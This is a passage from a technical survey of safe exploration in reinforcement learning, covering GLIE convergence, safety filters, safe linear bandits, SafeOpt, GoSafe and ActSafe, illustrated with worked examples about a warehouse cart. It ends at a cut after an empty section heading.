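With suitable step sizes, Q-learning finds the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Even an agent that always acts at random learns the right values, though it never uses them. SARSA learns the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its random moves, so the behaviour has to become optimal as well. Singh and colleagues prove that it does under two conditions, which they call "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration":

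1. The agent takes each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
2. In the limit, the agent takes the greedy action with probability 1.

Under a state-wise constraint, the theorem's conditions cover only certified actions, and the greedy action is the certified one with the highest estimated value. If the sets of certified actions are fixed, removing all other actions leaves an ordinary decision problem with fewer choices, so the theorem applies directly. If the sets grow during learning, they must eventually stop growing in a finite problem, and the conditions can apply from then on.

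The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state. Deleting actions can break this assumption. If a filter blocks the only door back into a storeroom, the cart may visit the storeroom once and never collect enough data about it. Restarting each run at the fork returns the cart there, but the cart still can't get to places that no safe route reaches.

Singh and colleagues show that ε-greedy selection meets both conditions if ε = c/n, where n counts the visits to the current state and c is between 0 and 1. This works because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. With ε = c/n², the agent also becomes greedy, but it stops exploring too soon. For c = 0.5, there is a 36% chance that it never makes a random draw in a given state.

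Even the valid schedule explores very slowly. With c = 0.5 and two safe actions, the agent randomly picks the worse-looking action about 1.9 times in its first 1,000 visits and 3.6 times in its first million. The condition guarantees that the agent eventually corrects a wrong estimate, but not within any useful time.

An agent can also keep ε constant. SARSA then converges to the best policy among those that keep exploring at that rate, which may differ from the best policy overall. In a small example by Singh and colleagues, one action is worth 75.8 and another 74.9 if the agent acts optimally afterwards. If half of its later actions are exploratory, the values fall to 58.6 and 58.8, making the second action better, because the first leads towards a state where a random move can lose a lot of reward. A safety test removes dangerous random moves from such a state but leaves safe ones that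 reduce reward.

### How greedy choice locks in

A bandit is a decision problem with a single state, where the agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions. Suppose two actions are both certified as safe. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while B gives 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, so B is better on average. A greedy agent tries each once and then always picks the action with the higher average reward so far, preferring B in a tie. If B's failures ever outnumber its successes, its average falls below A's and the agent never picks it again.

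Let x be the probability that this happens sooner or later. Either the first try of B fails, or it succeeds and the failures later have to catch up and then overtake:

$$x = 0.4 + 0.6\,x^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The correct probability is 2/3, because B's successes tend to pull ahead over time. The greedy agent therefore settles permanently on the worse action in two out of three attempts.

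Bandit theory measures such losses as regret, the total expected reward an agent gives up compared with always taking the best action. The greedy agent loses 0.1 per round whenever it gets stuck, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. An agent with a constant ε of 0.1 eventually learns that B is better, but it still takes A in 5% of rounds, which loses 0.005 per round on average. If regret grows more slowly than T, for example like √T, the average loss per round falls towards zero.

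Greedy choice can work without random exploration if the agent's circumstances vary in the right way. Suppose a ramp saves the cart b seconds when it is empty and slows it by b seconds when it is loaded. The true value of b is 1, but after an unlucky trip the cart estimates −0.5. It now avoids the ramp when empty, but on its next loaded trip it takes the ramp, expecting to save time. It loses a second instead and corrects its estimate.

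This requires the cart's model to use the same number for both cases, and both kinds of trip must keep occurring. A safety constraint can rule out one kind of trip. If the test certifies the ramp only for an empty cart, the cart never takes it while loaded, and the wrong estimate remains.

Greedy learners have also done well in practice. Singh and colleagues list a backgammon program that was the best in the world at the time, as well as systems for space shuttle scheduling, elevator control and mobile phone networks. The backgammon program may have succeeded partly because the dice take even a greedy player through many different positions.

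### Learning behind a perfect safety filter

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter which overrides unsafe actions does no lasting harm to learning if the filter is perfect. Many researchers have suspected that such filters hamper learning.

Their definition of safety is absolute: the probability of ever reaching a failure state must be zero. Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in Ω*. A perfect filter φ turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves proposals alone if they are already safe:

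$$\varphi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \varphi(s,a) = a\ \text{ if } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. In the resulting "filtered" decision process, proposing a has the same reward and the same consequences as executing φ(s,a). Their theorem has three parts:

- **Safe learning.** Whatever algorithm the agent uses, it never leaves Ω* during training.
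- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted problems with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process.
- **Optimality.** If a policy is within some margin of the best in the filtered process, then running it through the same filter gives a result within that margin of the best safe policy.

The theorem assumes that Ω* isn't empty, that every training run starts inside it, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter don't change over time. It also assumes some technical conditions for continuous states and actions.

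The optimality proof extends the Bellman argument for fixed safe action sets. The filter can output every safe action and no others, so the maximum over all proposals equals the maximum over safe actions. The filtered process therefore has the same Bellman operator, and so the same optimal values, as the original problem restricted to safe actions.

"No lasting harm" here means no loss compared with the best policy that never fails. If the spill counts as a failure, a perfect filter blocks the wet-floor shortcut because taking it carries a 5% chance of a skid. The cart then earns 8.1 instead of 9.5, and further learning can't recover the difference.

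The convergence part relies on the learning algorithm's own conditions. Oh and colleagues note in their proof that these include suitable step sizes and enough coverage of states and actions by the agent's executed policy. The filter doesn't provide that coverage. In the bandit example both actions are safe, so a perfect filter never intervenes, and the greedy agent still gets stuck two times out of three. The optimality part doesn't help an algorithm that converges only to local optima, because that part assumes a policy that is already nearly optimal. The theorem also doesn't bound how long learning takes, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work.

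### The test in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, using a two-wheeled robot called Car. In the Goal task, the robot must drive to a fixed target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it must follow a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall.

Computing a perfect filter is impractical beyond about six continuous state dimensions, and the robot's observations have 40 or 72. The researchers therefore trained a backup controller and a neural network that estimates how safe each state is, and used them to build two approximate filters. The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup controller, and accepts the action only if the simulated robot reaches a state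 known to be safe, such as a standstill.

With both filters, the agents learned using soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method with a random policy. The comparison methods were SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the run, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which sets a budget for expected cost. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

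| Method | Violations while learning the task | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | none | at least as high as plain SAC | clearly the highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | some, but fewer than without a filter | at least as high as plain SAC | similar to plain SAC |
| SAC, no filter | second most on Goal, most on Circle | high | below the rollout-based filter |
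| CPO | most on Goal, second most on Circle | much lower | close to nothing |

With more training, CPO caught up on Goal, and on Circle it reached roughly the level of plain SAC. The rollout-based filter also made learning much faster on Circle. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because an unfiltered agent driving fast near the wall commits many violations and wastes experience on them. The effect was smaller on Goal, where the robot can often drive straight to the target.

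The count of zero violations covers only the task policy's training. Training the backup controller took another 2 million simulated steps, 20 times the budget for Goal. CPO also used much smaller neural networks than the SAC agents. The experiment supports the claim that a good filter need not reduce performance. But all the filtered agents used SAC and so explored at random, which means the experiment can't show how much randomness they needed.

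### Ten safe choices in a row

Random exploration is slowest when a reward depends on a long sequence of correct choices. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with two safe actions. One action moves the agent forward and the other ends the run with a tiny reward. The agent earns a large reward only if it moves forward at all ten steps.

An agent that chooses uniformly at random succeeds once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs on average. At one run per second, that takes about 17 minutes. An ε-greedy agent does far worse if its early estimates favour the tiny reward. With ε = 0.1, it moves forward with probability 0.05 at each step, so its chance of success is

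$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$$

At one run per second, it would need more than 300,000 years. Both agents meet the condition of trying every action infinitely often.

A safety filter can make this search shorter or longer. If each step offered four actions and the filter removed two unsafe ones, the average number of runs needed under uniform random choice would fall from about a million to 1,024. That fits the faster learning on Circle. If the filter instead forced the agent into a detour with five more binary choices, the average would rise 32-fold.

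An agent that remembers and plans needs far fewer attempts. If it knows that the same action in the same state always has the same result, it can repeat the forward moves it has already found and then try something new. Each mistake rules out one wrong action, so it succeeds by its eleventh attempt at the latest.

The agent has to deliberately head for the states it has the least data on. If it only prefers the least-tried action in each state, it reaches the second step in half of its runs, the third in a quarter and so on, and may need 1,024 runs to reach the end.

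### Planning to explore within a budget

Bossens and Bishop (2021), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)*, apply this kind of planning to CMDPs. Their algorithm, E4, counts a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to predict its effects, rewards and costs accurately. The agent then works as follows:

1. In a known state, it checks whether its model already gives a nearly optimal policy within the budget. If so, it follows that policy.
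2. Otherwise, it plans a route to an unknown state.
3. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least often there.
4. Before each such step, it works out what returning to known states could cost in the worst case. When the budget is about to become too small for this, it switches to an escape policy that returns as quickly as possible.
5. It then stays in known states at low cost for a while before exploring again.

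In one example, the total budget is 25, each step in an unknown state costs at most 1, and the agent can get from any state to any other in an average of three steps or fewer. With the budget left after its earlier costs, the agent can spend 21 steps in unknown states, at least 18 of them trying out actions.

Bossens and Bishop prove that, with high probability, E4 finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time and keeps the expected cost within budget throughout. The agent never has to choose an action at random, but it must know upper limits on rewards and costs, and its set of possible models must contain the true one with high probability. It also needs low-cost policies for staying in known territory and a budget large enough to cover the return from any unknown state. These assumptions fail if the agent can enter a state it cannot leave, which is the danger Moldovan and Abbeel wanted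 their explorer to avoid.

"Polynomial" doesn't mean fast here. The number of visits that makes a state known grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{S\,T\,G}{\epsilon}\right)^4$$

where S is the number of states, T the planning horizon, G the largest possible discounted total of reward or cost, and ε the permitted error (not the exploration rate). With ten states, a discount factor of 0.98, rewards and costs of at most 1 per step and a permitted error of 1, the horizon is 196 and G is 50. The expression then comes to about 10²⁰. This is a worst-case bound, and a practical version could treat states as known much sooner, though without the proof.

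### Optimism about reward, caution about safety

In a linear bandit, each action is a list of numbers x, such as the settings of several machines, and its expected loss is a weighted sum μᵀx with unknown weights μ. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, also require that μᵀBx ≤ c in every round, where B and c are known. Their motivating example is a power grid, where an operator learns how customers respond to prices but must never overload the network.

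Their agent starts with a small set of actions that are safe for every possible μ, and draws from it uniformly at random for a fixed number of rounds. From the results, it computes a confidence set C that very probably contains the true weights. From then on it permits only actions that would be safe under all the weights in C, and picks the one with the lowest loss under the most favourable of them:

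$$x_t = \arg\min_{x \in D_t}\ \min_{v \in C_t} v^\top x, \qquad D_t = \{x : v^\top B x \le c \ \text{ for all } v \in C_t\}$$

The agent thus assumes the worst about safety and the best about performance. It favors actions whose loss is uncertain, and trying them reduces its uncertainty. This is a form of directed exploration known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. Random choice matters only in the opening rounds, where it ensures that the data cover every direction in the space of actions. A fixed rotation through enough different actions would provide the same coverage.

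Regret depends on how close the best safe action is to the safety limit. If that action leaves a margin and the agent knows the size of the margin, regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$. If the action is exactly at the limit, the bound rises to about $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 10,000 instead of 1,000. An action at the limit is hard to certify as safe because any remaining uncertainty leaves open the possibility that it is unsafe.

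In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2019) study agents whose expected reward must stay above a threshold in every round. Their agent knows one safe action at the start and combines it with exploratory ones. Suppose the safe action is worth 5, the threshold is 4 and no action is worth less than 0. A blend of 80% safe action and 20% of anything else is then worth at least 4. The agent uses data from these blends to certify more actions as safe, and it can choose greedily in later rounds. Its regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T log T, so greedy choice can be part of an efficient method if another part of the method explores.

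Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, uses random draws to do what an optimistic bonus does. The agent draws one plausible set of values from its current beliefs and acts greedily as if they were true. Suppose safe action A is known to be worth 0.5 and safe action B has an estimated value of 0.4. The optimistic rule adds two standard errors to each estimate. The table shows how often each rule picks B when the estimate has a standard error of 0.10, and after more data have reduced it to 0.04.

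| Rule | Standard error 0.10 | Standard error 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | never | never |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Optimistic | always | never |
| Thompson sampling | 16% | 0.6% |

Thompson sampling and ε-greedy selection both use randomness to choose actions, but only Thompson sampling adjusts the amount of exploration to what the agent still has to learn.

Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, prove a regret bound for a safe version of the method:

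$$O\big(d^{3/2}\log^{1/2} d \cdot T^{1/2}\log^{3/2} T\big)$$

Here d is the number of features that describe an action. The bound has the same order as the one for Thompson sampling without safety constraints. The paper also reports that the method enlarged the set of certified actions better than optimistic algorithms did, and attributes this to the method's randomness. This is the most direct argument for choosing at random under a safety constraint in the bandit literature covered here. But the evidence for the advantage is a comparison of particular algorithms, and the regret bound alone doesn't establish it.

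A budget on expected cost calls for the same combination of optimism and caution. The cart on the wet floor may spend 0.10 expected steps in the spill per run. Suppose it estimates that taking the shortcut adds 0.2 expected steps in the spill, give or take 0.1. If it is optimistic about this number, it assumes 0.1, takes the shortcut every time and uses twice its budget. If it is cautious, it assumes 0.3 and takes the shortcut on a third of its runs. The cautious policy is worth about 8.57, compared with 8.8 for the coin toss. Those runs also provide new data on the shortcut, so the cart can raise the share towards a half as its uncertainty shrinks. The best policy here is random anyway, so the cart explores simply by following it.

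### Softmax policies and the cost of a bad start

Policy-gradient methods build the randomness into the policy and shift its probabilities as they learn. In a bandit with a softmax policy, where each action has its own parameter $\theta_a$, the gradient of the policy's value V is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,\big(Q(a) - V\big)$$

The factor π(a) means that the policy learns slowly about actions it rarely takes. Suppose two safe actions are worth 1 and 0, and the agent follows the exact gradient with a step size of 0.1. Every step improves the policy, so the agent can't get trapped, but a bad start can cost it a great deal of time:

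| Starting probability of the better action | Updates until it reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 540 |
| 0.001 | about 5,060 |
| 0.0001 | about 50,100 |

These figures assume that the agent knows both values exactly. An agent that learns from samples tries the better action only about once in 1,000 choices when that action's probability is 0.001, and noise in the other samples can lower it further.

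One remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being random. The agent then maximises V + τH, where the entropy H measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions. With τ = 0.5, the policy that starts at 0.001 reaches 50% after about 1,320 updates instead of 5,060. But the bonus also changes the final policy. The best policy under the bonus is a softmax over the action values with temperature τ, which takes the better action only 88% of the time. To remove that loss, the agent has to reduce τ as it learns.

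In problems with many states, the gradient also depends on how often the agent visits each state. Consider the ten-step task without the tiny reward for stopping, where each step has one parameter for the agent's preference to move forward. If the agent follows a uniform policy and always starts at step one, the gradient with respect to the last parameter is about 0.0005. If it starts at a random step instead, the gradient is about 0.05, a hundred times larger, because one run in ten starts right before the reward.

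This is why proofs of global convergence often assume that every state has some probability of being the starting state. Researchers can usually meet this condition in a simulator, but usually not with a physical robot under safety constraints, because they would have to place the robot in every state, including those from which it can't recover.

### Even coverage under a constraint

An agent can visit the states of a problem evenly without choosing each action equally often. In the ten-step task, a policy that moves forward with probability 0.9 at every step reaches the end in 35% of runs, compared with 0.1% for the uniform policy.

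The penalty method of Wolf and colleagues makes even coverage the goal itself. The agent receives no reward from the task. It maximises the entropy H of its occupancy measure ρ, minus a penalty for breaking the constraint R(ρ) ≤ 0:

$$\min_\theta\ -H(\rho_\theta) + \beta\,\max\big(0,\ R(\rho_\theta)\big)^2$$

An agent could use such a policy to collect data before it learns a particular task. The proof that the final policy is nearly optimal requires the conditions on starting states and parameters described earlier, a smooth goal and constraint, at least one policy that satisfies the constraint, and a duality gap of zero. The method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-6}$ runs to bring both the expected shortfall in entropy and the expected constraint violation below $\epsilon$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about 64 times as many runs. Wolf and colleagues expect that better analysis or sampling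 could reduce this number.

One experiment, on a small grid with ten random seeds, compared the proposed penalty method with a primal-dual method, which adjusts the weight on violations during learning. Over the last 1,000 rounds of training, 92% of the penalty method's policies kept the violation to 0.01 or less, compared with 51% for the primal-dual method, whose policies kept oscillating around the limit.

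Once the penalty was large enough to enforce the constraint, increasing it further had little effect on the final entropy but slowed learning. The method converged after about 3,500 rounds with β = 0.1 and after about 10,000 with β = 100. A penalty is only a soft constraint, so it can't replace a safety filter when even one violation does damage.

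## What if the better policy lies outside what is known to be safe?

If the best safe policy needs an action that the safety test rejects, the agent cannot find that policy by choosing only among permitted actions, however long it learns. A test based on data usually rejects many safe actions at first, so the agent has to enlarge the set of permitted actions as well as choose within it.

Some permitted actions provide information about actions outside the known safe set, while others provide almost none. An action can therefore be worth trying because it would help certify other actions as safe, even if its own reward is certain to be poor.

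### How SafeOpt enlarges the safe set

SafeOpt is the best-known method of safe-set expansion. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, and Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, describe its steps in a form that suits robots. The agent chooses a whole policy at a time by choosing a setting x, such as the cart's cruising speed. After each run, it gets a noisy measurement of the reward and another of a safety margin, which must not fall below zero. At least one setting must be known to be safe at the start. SafeOpt then repeats five steps:

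1. The agent fits a Gaussian process to its measurements. This statistical model assumes that similar settings have similar results, and gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting. The agent uses them to compute a lower bound μ(x) − βσ(x) and an upper bound μ(x) + βσ(x), both for the reward and for the margin.
2. It certifies new settings with a Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how fast the margin can change. If a certified setting x has a margin of at least l(x), then another setting x′ is safe whenever $l(x) - L\,|x-x'| \ge 0$.
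3. It lists the maximisers, the certified settings that could still be the best. The upper bound on their reward is at least as high as the lower bound of every certified setting.
4. It lists the expanders, the certified settings that would certify at least one new setting if their margin turned out to equal its upper bound.
5. It tries the maximiser or expander with the widest interval between its bounds, for either reward or margin.

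Suppose the cart can choose speeds of 0.4, 0.5 and so on up to 1.0 metres per second, and the margin describes how far its load is from tipping. At 0.5, the cart reaches the lift just as the doors open. Slightly higher speeds leave it waiting in the aisle, which costs reward. At 0.9 it would catch an earlier lift and earn 10, but it doesn't know this yet. So far it has certified three speeds, with L = 2 and intervals of two standard deviations on each side:

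| Speed | Reward | Safety margin | Maximiser | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.0 ± 0.3 | 0.45 ± 0.04 | no | no |
| 0.5 | 8.0 ± 0.2 | 0.34 ± 0.04 | yes | no |
| 0.6 | 5.0 ± 0.8 | 0.30 ± 0.24 | no | yes |

The margin at 0.6 is at least 0.06, which guarantees safety only up to 0.63, but the margin could be as high as 0.54, which would make speeds up to 0.87 safe. This makes 0.6 an expander, and because it also has the widest intervals, SafeOpt tries it next. If the measurement has a noise of 0.04 and comes out at 0.30, the interval narrows to 0.30 ± 0.08, and the new lower bound of 0.22 guarantees safety up to 0.71. SafeOpt has then certified 0.7 without driving the cart at that speed, and it can continue from there towards 0.9.

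None of these steps is random. With high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and finds the best setting that such steps can reach, to within a chosen precision. This guarantee assumes that the true reward and margin are smooth enough for the Gaussian process and that L is correct. If L is too low, the agent may certify an unsafe speed as safe. If the designer sets L to 4 to be careful, a margin of 0.30 lets the cart certify speeds only 0.075 metres per second higher, even if it measures the margin perfectly, so it never gets from 0.6 to 0.7.

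In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) call this constant difficult to tune in practice and do not use it. Their agent certifies a setting if the Gaussian process's own lower bound on the margin is at least zero, and a setting stays in the set once it has been certified.

### Why seeking reward can stop the expansion

An optimistic agent facing the cart's choice drives at a speed of 0.5, because its upper bound on reward is 8.2 at that speed and only 5.8 at 0.6. Further runs at 0.5 confirm a reward of about 8, so the agent never goes back to 0.6 and never certifies 0.7 as safe. Thompson sampling does no better, since it picks 0.6 less than once in a trillion choices if the errors in the two estimates are independent.

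These agents are right about the rewards, unlike the greedy agent that gave up on a better action after an unlucky start. The speed of 0.6 is worse than 0.5, but trying it would certify other speeds as safe, and neither rule takes this into account. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument against both optimism and Thompson sampling, and traces it to the original SafeOpt paper.

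Bottero and colleagues show the same failure in max-value entropy search, even though it is designed to gather information. This rule picks the setting whose measurement would reveal most about the highest achievable reward. In their one-dimensional example, the best safe setting lies beyond the right edge of the certified set. The right edge almost certainly has a low reward, so the rule keeps measuring near the left edge, where the best certified setting probably is. As a result, the set doesn't grow far enough to include the true optimum.

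Seeking reward can still expand the safe set if reward rises towards the set's edge, because an optimistic agent keeps measuring there. In a linear model, measuring one action also makes the estimates for many others more precise, which may be why Moradipari and colleagues found that Thompson sampling expanded the certified set well.

Random choice can help where optimism fails. With ε = 0.1 and three certified speeds, an ε-greedy cart drives at 0.6 about once in 30 runs, and a single run at that speed is enough to certify 0.7. But the rate depends on the share of certified settings that are expanders. With one expander among 1,000 certified settings, the agent would try it about once in 10,000 runs, while SafeOpt can select it directly.

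An agent can also put too much effort into expanding the safe set. According to Bottero and colleagues, a rule that only seeks to enlarge the set keeps measuring near the edge until no further expansion is possible, then reduces the remaining uncertainty there to very low values before turning to the interior, where the best setting may be. Chan and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Bottero and colleagues, use a more direct approach. Their agent first looks for the most promising setting, whether or not it is certified safe. It then measures the most uncertain certified setting near the part of the edge closest to that target.

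### Measuring information about safety

The width of a setting's interval only indirectly indicates how useful measuring it would be for certifying other settings as safe. An uncertain setting may have little connection with those outside the safe set, or its measurements may be too noisy to be useful. Bottero and colleagues therefore directly calculate how much information a measurement would provide about the safety of other settings.

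For any setting z, they express the uncertainty about whether z is safe as an entropy. It is highest, at about 0.69, when safe and unsafe are equally likely, and it falls to zero as the agent becomes certain. For each certified setting x, the agent computes how much a measurement at x would reduce this entropy on average, and takes the largest reduction over all z. It compares the result with the information that the same measurement would provide about the best reward:

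$$x_{n+1} = \arg\max_{x \in S_n}\ \max\{\alpha_{\text{safety}}(x),\ \alpha_{\text{reward}}(x)\}$$

Here $S_n$ is the certified set and the two α terms are the two amounts of information. These amounts have the same unit, so the designer doesn't need to choose how to weight expansion against optimisation.

Suppose the cart estimates the margin at 0.7 to be 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.20. That speed has a 16% chance of being unsafe, and the entropy is 0.44. If the margins at 0.6 and 0.7 have a correlation of 0.9 in the model, one measurement at 0.6 would lower the entropy to 0.23 on average. If the margins at 0.5 and 0.7 have a correlation of 0.7, a measurement at 0.5 would lower it only to 0.42, mainly because the cart already has a precise estimate of the margin at 0.5.

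Bottero and colleagues prove that their method respects the constraint with high probability and learns the value of the best reachable safe setting to any desired precision. The method tries to expand the known safe region when sampling at its edge would give more information than sampling its interior, even if the best reward cannot be at the edge.

### States the agent must reach and leave

The cart can choose any certified speed at the start of a run. It can't choose its location so freely, because it has to drive there and may need to get back. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) carry SafeOpt's approach over to such problems in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. A state is open to exploration only if it meets three conditions:

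- The lower bound on its safety margin passes the test.
- The agent can reach it from the known safe set without crossing a state that fails the test.
- The agent can return from it to the known safe set in the same way.

Suppose squares 1 to 5 of a warehouse floor form an aisle, and the cart starts on square 1. A one-way ramp leads from square 3 down to square 6, and the only way out of 6 leads through square 7 back to 1. All squares pass the margin test except 4 and 7. The cart may visit 2 and 3. It may not visit 5, because it would have to cross 4 to get there, or 6, because it would have to cross 7 to leave. If measurements on square 3 certify square 4, the cart may visit both 4 and 5. Certifying 7 would let it visit 6 and 7.

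The return condition matches Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that their explorer have a guaranteed way back. It also means that the agent must spend time travelling to its next measurement, so the most uncertain state isn't always the best one to visit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) expand the safe region first and then maximise reward within it.

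Planning such routes is simplest when every move has a known result. If each move instead has a 5% chance of sliding the cart onto a square outside the certified set, the chance of at least one slide over 20 moves is 64%. The agent must then either require every square it might land on to pass the test, which shrinks the set, or limit the total probability of leaving the set. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends safe exploration to such stochastic dynamics.

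### Safe regions with a gap between them

Suppose the load sways dangerously at speeds of 0.7 and 0.8 but is stable at 0.9. SafeOpt can't cross this gap. If it could certify 0.9 from 0.6, it would also certify 0.7 and 0.8, which are closer to 0.6 and need less margin. With a correct Lipschitz constant, it can't certify those two speeds because they are unsafe, so the cart stays at 0.5. That speed is a local optimum when only steps that SafeOpt can certify are permitted.

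GoSafe, the method of Baumann and colleagues, takes advantage of the fact that a bad controller rarely fails at once. The robot can try an uncertified controller, monitor what happens, and switch to a safe backup before any damage occurs. To do this, it has to know which backup works from which state. GoSafe therefore certifies pairs of controller settings and starting states, and works in three stages:

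1. The robot runs SafeOpt from its normal starting state, until this neither expands the set nor offers a better candidate.
2. It tries certified controllers from other certified starting states, to learn from how many states a backup could rescue it.
3. It tries uncertified controllers from certified starting states. If the robot reaches the border of the states from which a backup is known to work, the backup takes over. If a run ends without such an intervention, the robot adds the new controller to the safe set and returns to the first stage to explore around it.

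The second stage comes before the third because a robot with few known backup states would have to interrupt most of its trials. A controller whose trial was interrupted may still be safe, so GoSafe tries it again if the backup states later expand far enough. Even when it searches outside the safe set, GoSafe picks the most uncertain candidate instead of a random one.

Baumann and colleagues prove that the robot satisfies its constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen limit. With the same probability, GoSafe finds a nearly optimal controller among those it can reach. These include the global optimum if the best controller never takes the robot to the border of the states it can learn to recover from. This condition can fail for the cart with the swaying load. To cruise at 0.9, the cart has to accelerate through 0.7 and 0.8. Moving briefly at those speeds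 may be harmless, but GoSafe interrupts every attempt if no backup is known to work from there.

The proof also assumes a finite list of controller settings, smooth and deterministic dynamics, a safe initial controller, and continuous monitoring. Real sensors take measurements at intervals, so a practical system has to switch to the backup somewhat before the border.

Baumann and colleagues tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a horizontal arm that a motor rotates to keep the pole upright. The robot learned two controller gains and had to keep both the arm and the pole within 90 degrees of their target positions. After 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second, it began to search globally. Most of the uncertified controllers triggered the backup, and the pole never fell. The search eventually found a second safe region, whose best controller earned slightly more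 reward than the best in the first. SafeOpt would have stayed in the first region.

A comparison method that allows failures during learning found a similar controller much faster, after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another. It dropped the pole 10 times in the first run and 7 times in the second. The experiment supports the claim that a backup can get a learner across an unsafe gap, but the improvement in reward was small and the task had only two controller gains to tune.

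*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to systems with more state dimensions, such as a robot arm. As and colleagues point out that this whole family of methods still doesn't scale to policies with as many parameters as a neural network.

### Exploring with a learned model

ActSafe learns a model of how the world responds to actions, so it doesn't have to list policies one by one. It sets a budget for the expected cost of each episode. The agent keeps a set of models that are consistent with its data, and certifies a policy only if the highest expected cost that any of them predicts is within the budget.

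Learning has two phases. In the first, the agent ignores the task's reward and picks the certified policy whose states and actions it can predict least well:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi \in S_n}\ \max_{f \in M_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \sigma_{n-1}(s_t,\pi(s_t))\rVert\Big]$$

Here $S_n$ is the set of certified policies, $M_n$ the set of plausible models, and σ the uncertainty about the next state. As the uncertainty shrinks, the highest predicted cost falls and more policies fit the budget. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent enters the second phase and maximises the task's reward within the enlarged set.

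As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every episode. After enough episodes of exploration, its policy is within ε of the best one that it could certify in H rounds of expansion. The required number of episodes grows in proportion to

$$\frac{(H+1)\,T^6}{\epsilon^2}$$

apart from other factors that depend on the problem and on the number of episodes itself. Doubling the length T of an episode multiplies this expression by 64.

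In the theory, a new policy enters the set only if it is extremely close to a certified one. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and costs and next states change by at most one unit per unit of action. A policy whose actions differ from a certified policy's by only 0.001 at every step then needs 1.01 units of unused budget, when the total cost can't exceed 10. With 1,000 steps per episode, the required amount is larger than any possible total cost.

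The practical version drops the closeness test and accepts any policy that stays within budget under pessimistic predictions. This test could even accept a policy on the far side of an unsafe gap, if the model predicted well enough there. Safety then depends on how accurate the model's uncertainty estimates are. For camera-based tasks, As and colleagues base those estimates on the disagreement among several neural networks, so the proof no longer applies directly.

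### What happened when exploration was random or greedy

On a simulated pendulum with a Gaussian process model, ActSafe incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration. A version of ActSafe without pessimism was unsafe, and so was OPAX, which uses uncertainty to guide exploration but has no safety constraint. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than either.

The camera-based tests used Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, with a cost budget of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. For the first 200,000 of 5 million steps, the agents collected data without any penalty for violations. After that, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the comparison methods, but got slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA.

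As and colleagues also varied the exploration rule. On three navigation tasks with rare rewards, they replaced the search for uncertainty with greedy maximisation of the task's reward. The greedy agent did substantially worse on all three. On a task where a cart has to swing up a pole and keep it balanced, they compared four rules:

| Exploration rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty only, within the certified set (ActSafe) | best |
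| Task reward plus a bonus for uncertainty | found a useful policy, but a worse one than ActSafe |
| Task reward only | no useful policy |
| Uniformly random actions | no useful policy |

The random agent wasn't limited to certified policies. It explored with an unsafe one and could go where ActSafe could not, but it still failed to collect enough data for a good model. This is evidence against exploring such a task with random actions, but it doesn't test random choice among safe policies. An agent that drew one certified policy at random and followed it for a whole episode would behave quite differently, because random pushes to the left and right tend to cancel out when an agent draws a new action at every step.

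The constraint sometimes made exploration easier. On the same task, OPAX did not explore enough in the 1 million steps that ActSafe used, but found an optimal policy after 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller region that ActSafe had to explore, where the rewarding states were easier to find. OPAX violated the constraint in both cases.

### Expanding the set while doing the task

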